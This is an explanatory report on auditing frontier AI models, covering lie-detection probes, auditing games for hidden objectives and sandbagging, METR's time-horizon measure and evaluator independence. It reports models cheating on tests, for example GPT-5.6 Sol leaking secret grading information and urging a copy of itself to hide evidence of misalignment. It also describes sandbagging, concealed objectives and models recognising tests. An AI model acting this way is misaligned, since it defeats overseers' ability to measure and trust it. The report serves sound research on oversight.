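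The probes did much worse on that kind of lie. The researchers tested them, without retraining, on models that denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, models that deliberately chose a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, and models that misdescribed their own character. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

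Deeper access sometimes made these results worse. On the multiple-choice lies, scores peaked when the probe had access to word probabilities and fell modestly once it had access to hidden layers. For probes with hidden-layer access, training on more transcripts also lowered the average score on new kinds of lie by 0.015 to 0.028. These probes probably overfit, learning details specific to their training examples, such as traces of the instruction to deceive, that are absent when a model lies for another reason.

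This is a serious problem for real audits, because an auditor rarely has thousands of labelled examples of the kind of lie they are looking for. Lies may also be rare. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie and a probe wrongly flags 2% of honest replies, the auditor has to sort through about 20 false alarms for every lie.

### What small classifiers can't show

The classifiers in the fairness and swapped-answer experiments take five numbers as input and have fewer than 900 parameters. The largest fairness probe had 200,000 parameters, more than 200 times as many as the classifier it was auditing. A frontier model would be much larger than the probe, so we can't infer from the findings about probe size how much computing power an auditor would need to audit one.

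The researchers also trained the probes on more than 1,000 similar classifiers whose flaws they knew, but nobody has that many frontier models with known flaws to train on. A hundred queries may cover five-number inputs reasonably well, but that doesn't show how many prompts would cover everything people ask a chatbot. A frontier model also has many more layers, and the useful one might be at a different depth.

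The basic logic should hold at any size, though the numbers may not carry over. An auditor can see a difference between average outputs by looking at the outputs, and can't tell from a bare yes or no which question it answers.

The lie-detection experiment comes closer to real conditions, but it covers only one audit task and uses conversations from a benchmark. In all three experiments, "access" means reading a model's activations. None tested what an auditor gains from retraining the model, reading its training data or interviewing staff.

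### The hidden-objective game

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a flaw into a model, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in 2025. They built a model that exploited the biases of a reward model, a program that scores replies during training. If the reward model favours long replies, for instance, the model would pad its answers whether or not this helps the user. They also trained the model to conceal what it was doing.

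*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The team that could only send queries failed. Goyal and colleagues attribute the successes to access to the model's weights and training data. This is good evidence that deeper access helped, but only one team lacked it, and a different team might have found the objective by sending better queries.

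The comparison also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data. A team could in principle win by reading the training data, without looking inside the model. Later work on the same model helps separate the two. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an AI agent that found the root cause without the training data, using a tool that translates activations into words. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an earlier agent, which could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools, succeeded 42% of the time when it could pool the findings of many runs.

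### When a model hides its ability

Finding a model that sandbags has proved harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by a team from UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a game with five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they did worse on certain tests than they could have, and three did not. The people who built the models also gave them odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

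The auditors first had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on the activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. The probes worked better than reading transcripts and correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but they also falsely flagged the harmless habits. The auditors had trouble deciding which of the conflicting evidence to trust.

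The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. This time they caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

Retraining was far more useful for restoring the hidden ability than for proving that a model had hidden it. Retraining on one correct worked example from the relevant test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. But models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This may not matter much to a developer or evaluator who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because they need the score after retraining.

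The game was deliberately hard. Its builders could train the models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might, and sandbagging that arises by accident may be easier to detect. But Taylor and colleagues warn that a model pursuing its own goals might resist retraining better than theirs did. They also had only one team of auditors, so the results can't be used to estimate a detection rate reliably.

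Auditors may need much less access when a model does not try to hide its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own audit process on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit, and a researcher with two hours to study the results identified all five models correctly from their behaviour. An outside evaluator might still find this difficult, because the saboteurs behaved almost normally on most tasks unrelated to Anthropic, so an auditor needs realistic examples of the company's internal work to elicit the sabotage.

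### Do interpretability tools help?

Auditing games with human auditors are slow, and an auditor can't replay one after learning the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They made 56 versions of Llama, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or flattering users. They trained some versions on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it, then trained all of them not to confess. The agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

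With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target model. It used a second AI model to write many varied passages, which the target then continued as raw text, outside the usual chat format. A model trained to hide a secret in conversation may reveal it when continuing a document. The two next-best tools didn't look inside the model either. They worked by starting the model's reply for it or getting it to write the user's messages.

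Tools that used the model's internals gave mixed results. On versions trained on documents, with the milder of two kinds of training against confession, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On versions with the stronger kind, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. One tool, called steering, altered the activations to make the target more honest, but it reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

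Even accurate evidence didn't always help. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. An interpretability tool found internal features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable one might have understood the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between finding evidence and using it may narrow as agents improve.

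Comparisons like this can also overstate the value of interpretability tools. If the auditor without internal access asks poor questions, a tool may look useful even though better questions would have worked just as well. *Pando* (2026) therefore compares tools with prompting on a matched budget, and separates models that explain their behaviour faithfully from those that give false explanations or none. When the explanations are faithful, prompting matches or beats every internal method. *How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly finds a strong correlation (0.79) between how often a model states its planted bias and how often an audit without internal access finds it. The benefit of internal tools depends on the bias. All three tools tested helped with racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find.

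Inspecting a model's internals is most promising when its output offers no clues. The tool that helped to solve the hidden-objective game, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that researchers used such tools while training Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the reply mentioned grading.

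A query-only auditor would probably have missed this, but the descriptions aren't proof. The model that writes them is a full language model, so it can add plausible guesses that go beyond the activation, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* warns. An auditor should treat each description as a lead to check against other evidence.

In nearly all these experiments, researchers planted the flaws with narrow extra training. This is a weakness because, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes, nobody knows whether tools that help to find planted behaviours will also help to find ones that arise naturally. Flaws that develop over the whole of training may be spread more thinly through the model and be harder to find.

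### Which access to ask for

An evaluator checking how often a model discriminates, refuses or makes mistakes should usually ask for more queries rather than deeper access, because these rates are averages over outputs the evaluator can already see. The fairness experiment measured only discrimination, but the same reasoning applies to other rates.

If an evaluator suspects the developer of faking the model's answers, more queries of the same kind won't help. The evaluator needs evidence that ties each answer to the question, such as internal activations. A secure enclave that the evaluator has checked might also work, without exposing the model's internals. Permission to retrain the model is the most useful access for finding out whether it is hiding an ability, even if the result doesn't reveal whether the model was sandbagging.

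There is too little evidence on hidden objectives to say how much internal access helps auditors find them. A sensible auditor would start with varied prompts, including ones outside the normal chat format, and then examine the model's internals for leads. They would also want the training data, though no experiment here isolates what it adds. Internals clearly help auditors detect lies when they have examples of the same kind of lie, but nobody has shown that internals help reliably with new kinds.

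Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. That would give evaluators and developers more room to negotiate, since a developer that wants to protect its weights could allow many more queries instead. But it would be risky to set a fixed number of extra queries to make up for less access. With Mistral's model, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave better results than 100 with one layer (0.88 against 0.85), while with Alibaba's, the 100 with one layer gave much better results (0.98 against 0.88). An auditor can't tell in advance which of these models a new one will resemble.

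## What expertise does it take to interpret the results?

An inspector with good access has scores, transcripts of what the model did, company documents and interview notes. Interpreting them takes at least six skills. Brundage and colleagues expect that even a whole auditing organisation may lack some of the expertise it needs, and suggest subcontracting or forming a joint team if so.

| Skill | What can go wrong without it |
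|---|---|
| Elicitation | The tester mistakes a badly set-up model for a weak one |
| Experimental design and statistics | The reader takes noise, or a side effect of the method, for a finding |
| Reading transcripts of long runs | A run that cheated counts as a success, or a broken task counts as a failure |
| Interpretability | The auditor takes a plausible account of the model's internals for proof |
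| Subject knowledge, such as biology or cyber security | Fluent nonsense looks dangerous, or a dangerous answer looks harmless |
| Knowledge of how the company works | A finding about one model passes for a finding about the company |

Testers can fail to draw out a model's full abilities even when they built the model. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could work out how often to risk a harmful action. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company "under-elicited" the model so badly that it undermined the company's own confidence in the result. Anyone who didn't know this would find a low score on that test reassuring.

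Subject knowledge matters most when judging how much a model's mistakes would hinder someone using it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones, partly because it still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. Only someone who knows laboratory work can judge whether a given error would stop a weapons project or just delay it by an afternoon.

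Knowing what happens inside a company can change how someone interprets public evidence. In September 2026 METR (2026) spent ten business days testing Opus 5.5 remotely on five tasks, to help judge whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research. METR said this work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In another study, METR drew on internal data and estimated that progress was at roughly twice its earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump. The unreleased models made that argument hard to maintain. Even with inside knowledge, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit the evidence together, according to METR's summary,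 which is reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

### What a 50% time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, shows how much interpretation can go into a single number. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes.

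METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has more than 100 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. For most of them, it pays skilled people to do the task and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve amounts to this formula:

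chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. In a list of the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen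 and operating it.

### One set of runs, three answers

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade the final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

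METR then had to decide what to do with these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three treatments have a drawback. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, so it may understate the model's ability. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding the answers instead of doing the task. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide, from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

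METR considered none of the three figures robust. It regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. In an analysis published in March, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so 71 and 270 hours are both extrapolations. The 11.3-hour estimate falls within the usable range, but it depends on METR having caught the cheating and on the decision to count it as failure. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Even without cheating, the estimate depends on the choice of curve. METR found that reasonable alternatives cut the 50% horizon for recent models by up to 35%.

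METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This seems reasonable for a model whose other scores are close to its rivals'. But an argument from the trend is weakest for a model that breaks it, which is the kind evaluators most need to notice.

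The cheating also needed interpreting. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in incidents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the company trains and monitors its models.

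### What a reader of one number should ask

Suppose a regulator imposed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. Based on the same runs, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's standard rule on cheating but covered under either alternative. Whoever wrote the rule would have decided whether the duties applied, perhaps without knowing it.

The press and public often see only the headline figure. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says the technology world follows each update to METR's chart closely. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* did better by reporting all three treatments. A regulator should ask for all three as well, along with the confidence interval and the number of tasks near the estimate, and should ask whether the evaluator endorses the figure.

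The uncertainty has grown as models have improved. In November 2025, METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ranged from 75 to 350 minutes. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to over 20. One of the measure's main authors wrote of having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. In April 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was warning that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

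Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing of substance from METR's measure, because the tasks are contrived and the human completion times come from a small, biased sample. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI manages much shorter tasks there. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than real work.

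Witkin's objection is strong against a precise figure for one model but weaker against the long-term trend. The tasks take people from seconds to many hours, so if the human times were off by a factor of two, the horizon's apparent growth rate would barely change. The recent part of the trend is less certain because the human times for most of the longest tasks are only estimates.

### When the model recognises the test

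Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Apollo ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier cases, both from 2025. Apollo saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. The true rates may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

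Li and colleagues directly measured how well 12 models could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 would be guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

This shows that models can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that they wonder about it unprompted or act on it. The evidence on their behaviour is mixed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to behave differently when it recognised a test, then altered its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. But Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do.

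*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often. Knecht and colleagues' result suggests that this may have been overcautious. But their result concerns models whose outputs mention recognising a test, so it can't rule out a problem in a model that recognises one without mentioning it. An evaluator also can't assume that a new model will behave like earlier ones.

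As with GPT-5.5, a clean result may therefore hold only while the model thinks someone is checking. Bad results can mislead too. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it has worked out that the simulation has no real consequences.

### How many people can do this?

Small teams do much of the outside work. METR's *Updates* report that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. One or two skilled people can evidently achieve a lot, but because they found new flaws so quickly, the companies could probably use more people like them.

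METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it still describes its capacity as limited. A time-horizon test takes at least one to two weeks, and METR's tracker lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published figure. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine model evaluation reports for 2025 and two for 2026. Over the same period METR took on longer reviews of whole companies, so the drop may reflect a change of priorities as much as a shortage of staff.

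Evaluators also compete for staff with AI developers, which include some of the richest companies in the world, because both need people who can build a good harness or read a model's activations. Some people move between the two. For example, the paper that introduced the time horizon lists an Anthropic affiliation for work done at METR. Such moves spread knowledge of how to evaluate models, but they can leave the evaluator short of staff.

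Government institutes add some capacity, partly by working with other groups. *EvalDetectBench* has five authors, two from UK AISI and three from LASR Labs, a research group. Brundage and colleagues don't want the public to depend entirely on governments having enough expertise, so they propose growing a pool of private auditors. They suggest an accreditation scheme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. Accreditation could help buyers identify competent auditors, but it wouldn't train anybody by itself.

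### Using AI to audit AI

AI systems already do part of the reading. One time-horizon test produces about 1,000 runs, which would take a person more than 300 hours to read at 20 minutes each. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits AI review of GPT-5's reasoning with finding many cases of cheating and helping to show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, or "sandbagging". Among developers, Anthropic used an AI grader to look for sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts from its tests of Opus 4.6, and OpenAI combined human red-teamers with large-scale automated testing before the general release of GPT-5.6.

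AI reviewers help more with reading the results than with judging what they mean. An AI reviewer could have flagged every exploit GPT-5.6 Sol used, but someone at METR would still have had to decide how to score them.

AI reviewers also have biases that a human might not expect. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the model that wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts. Every reviewer rated the same Claude model's transcripts as the most like real use. Questions that worked well with one reviewer sometimes did little better than chance with another, so an evaluator who changes reviewers has to check the method again.

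A model used as a reviewer may also be too weak for the job. METR (2026) found that detection accuracy depended on how strong the reviewing model was relative to the model under review. This is a problem for outsiders when the model they are inspecting is stronger than any they can use as a reviewer.

Most troubling, the reviewer might help the model it is supposed to check. OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. An evaluator who used that model to review its own transcripts would be relying on the copy to refuse such instructions. Li and colleagues found little sign that judges treated transcripts from their own model family differently, but the judges were only asked whether a transcript came from a test, and they had nothing to cover up.

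Using another company's model as the reviewer should reduce this risk, though both models may still miss the same problems. Evaluators can also plant known examples of misbehaviour among the transcripts and count how many the reviewer misses. Reading a random sample of the unflagged runs would also help. None of these checks helps if a model can tamper with the records before anyone reads them, which is why METR argued in October 2026 that companies should protect their logging tools as security-critical infrastructure.

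### What specialists miss

Specialists can test only for harms that somebody has thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the planning stage determines which impacts get attention and which groups have a say. It also reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A team of programmers and biologists will probably write good tests for programming and biology but may miss harms in other fields.

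Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. A user who talks to a chatbot every night for six months, or that person's family, may notice a growing dependence that no ten-day test could reveal. A nurse may recognize that a plausible answer would be dangerous on a particular ward. Much of the harm from a general-purpose system depends on the setting, which these people know.

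Users usually can't tell how common a problem is, or whether the cause lies in the model, its instructions or a filter. Someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may not see that as harm. Users' reports are therefore most useful for deciding what to test. Specialists can then measure how often the problem happens.

Technical skill doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, so affected people also have a claim to be heard on that question. They bear the consequences and, as Brundage and colleagues observe, have little ability to scrutinise or contest them.

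## Who chooses the inspectors, and how independent are they?

Most outside inspectors of frontier models get access because a developer invited them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers. Another developer replied that it had used outside organisations but preferred not to disclose which ones, so outsiders cannot judge how independent they were.

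NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that included a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The promise is voluntary. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who carries out the reviews.

Government institutes usually need a developer's agreement too. OpenAI describes itself as one of the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with US CAISI and UK AISI. Taxpayers fund these institutes, so they don't need a developer's business, but politicians can interrupt their work. The Trump administration blocked American companies from passing their models to the UK institute. According to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, the administration lifted the block in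 autumn 2026, allowing the institute early access for safety tests.

### Testing without an invitation

Anyone can test a public model without asking permission, as METR did with several Chinese ones. But testing a closed product such as ChatGPT usually requires an account, and the terms of service may forbid what a safety tester needs to do. For example, to find out whether a chatbot will help a fraudster, a researcher has to send the requests a fraudster would send. If the company closes the account, the researcher can't finish the study or check later whether the company fixed the problem.

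ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reports that more than 200 researchers signed an open letter in March 2024. They complained that companies applied rules against misuse too broadly, which made auditors fear account bans or legal action. The legal fear had some basis, because OpenAI had claimed that The New York Times' attempts to look for copyright problems in ChatGPT amounted to "hacking". Unlike a large newspaper, a doctoral student probably can't afford to answer such a claim.

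The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* introduces a paper in which Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors asked companies for a safe harbour, meaning legal and technical protection for research done in good faith. The legal protection would stop a company from suing researchers who keep to the conditions, and the technical protection would stop it from closing their accounts.

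A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so a safe harbour needs some test of good faith. If the company applies that test, it is choosing its inspectors again. An independent body could apply it instead, though it would have to act fast when a filter shuts down somebody's account.

Companies seem to have been slow to offer these protections. Eight months after the letter, Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reported that experts at a workshop were still calling for them. In a later talk, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre still described legal protection as limited or absent. He also said that people who find a flaw email one company, or post it on social media before somebody else does. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, then, only one company may be told privately, or all of them may find out when the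 public does.

### The parts of independence

Researchers whom a company hasn't invited can choose their own questions, but they have little access to its models. Invited evaluators get more access in exchange for some of their independence. How much independence they give up depends on who chooses what they examine and how, who pays, what personal ties they have to the company, and whether they need it to invite them back.

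An inspector can choose its methods without choosing what it inspects, as in OpenAI's November agreement with METR. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, the first assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. Even an excellent assessment of this run could therefore miss a problem that arose in another.

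Money can influence an evaluator even when nobody attaches conditions to it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor has to ask whether it will lose business if its report is unfavourable. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* raises a similar worry about companies that rank models using secret test questions while doing business with the models' developers. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully under reforms that included a change in who chose and paid them.

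Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for future access, and may soften a report to keep it, without being asked to. Evaluators also need the developer's employees to be willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the firings.

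AEF-1, a standard that Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues wrote in 2025 for the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. Evaluators must be able to send the model any queries they like, and ideally to see its internals. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat their tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results, and be open about how they worked. An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still depend on the developer for its income.

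### Faculty and METR at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists the work as red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic pays for this work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluation.

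Nine months earlier, Anthropic had announced another partnership with Accenture, to sell Claude. The two companies set up a joint business group, planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, and began developing products for banks, healthcare companies and governments. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture also became the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Because Faculty is part of Accenture, an Anthropic customer, it doesn't strictly count as a third-party evaluator.

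On the day Anthropic announced its choice of Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions, which are that no frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator, and that the evaluator should have no other significant business with such companies and accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* attributes the letter to a group of evaluators. Some of these evaluators may be competing with Accenture for this work, so the conditions need judging on their merits.

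Faculty meets the condition on ownership but fails the one on other business. Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt Claude, and it could lose some of that work if Claude were reported to be unsafe. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture has a similar partnership with OpenAI. That second partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic but also gives it a stake in businesses trusting AI in general. However, Accenture has a good reason to find Claude's flaws before its clients do.

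There is no public sign that Faculty's pay depends on its findings. The letter's conditions would allow ordinary fees, so Anthropic could meet them by paying an evaluator that does no other business with AI developers. An ordinary fee can still affect the findings if the evaluator expects to lose the next contract over a critical report.

It is too early to check Faculty's work against AEF-1. In September Anthropic said nobody had yet agreed on standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Reuters later reported that Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. If this right applies to Faculty's reports, it conflicts with AEF-1's condition that evaluators control how they present their results.

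METR has a stronger claim to financial independence. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, though it accepts free model access and tokens. According to CNBC, it investigated the Hugging Face incident without payment from OpenAI. METR reported $71 million in commitments in August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. This outside funding allows it to place people inside a developer without charging the developer.

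Critics still question METR's independence. AFP reports that some, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, point to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. None of the letter's three minimum conditions covers such ties, but a donor with a stake in Anthropic might prefer a reassuring report, and evaluators may go easy on friends or possible future employers. METR should therefore disclose the ties and keep the people most affected off the team. The ties alone don't show that any of its findings are wrong.

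METR also comes closer to meeting AEF-1. Its team has broad access, and Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists Anthropic's requirements for its evaluators. Among other things, they must not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team works in Anthropic's office and on its equipment, so it depends on the company operationally. Faculty's fees are hard to reconcile with the financial requirement, unless Anthropic means that Accenture has enough money not to depend on them.

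Anthropic says that pooled or government sources should fund evaluators in the long term. With a pooled fund, developers would all contribute and the fund would pay the evaluators. A single developer could then no longer punish a critical evaluator by withholding its fee, but it could still hire a more lenient one next time unless the fund also chose the evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators may start "rubber-stamping" to keep the developers' business. Government licensing would keep out the worst evaluators, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed one.

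### Why developers want to choose

Developers choose their own evaluators mainly because of the risk that an evaluator will carry secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, the precautions under discussion include having employees watch evaluators at work and barring someone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. These precautions would make leaks less likely, but they would also reduce the evaluators' independence. Employees may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is watching, and an evaluator with only one client has more to lose by upsetting it.

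Some of this caution is reasonable. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An evaluator working inside a developer would be a much more attractive target.

Developers also want evaluators to be skilled. Anthropic chose Accenture partly for its knowledge of how businesses use AI, and it requires evaluators to understand how a test can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to be aligned. People with these skills are scarce, and even METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the Accenture deal is not exclusive, and that Anthropic expects frontier developers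 to work with several evaluators at once. Using several evaluators would also help address the concern of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

A developer can also have honest reasons to pick a demanding evaluator. OpenAI says outside assessments protect it against blind spots, and an evaluator who finds nothing doesn't help with that. But a company that wants to learn about its flaws privately may be less willing to share them with its customers.

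These reasons justify letting a developer reject an evaluator who is careless with secrets or doesn't know the subject, but not letting the developer choose freely among the rest. An outside body could vet evaluators and assign one, and the developer could object if it gave a reason.

### Who designs the test and who runs it

An evaluator who chooses the questions may still have to rely on somebody else to run the test. Adan and colleagues study this problem with a framework called PAAI, for Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence. Power includes design authority, which is deciding what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs. Access covers the terms on which others provide these resources, such as how long they last and whether the evaluator can renew them. Adequacy covers whether the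 test is rigorous and suits the place it is meant to inform. Independence is the ability to choose targets, run tests, publish and continue without anyone's approval.

Adan and colleagues sort evaluations by who holds each kind of power.

| Configuration | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, or shared | Others | A Spanish study using ultrasound scans from five African countries |
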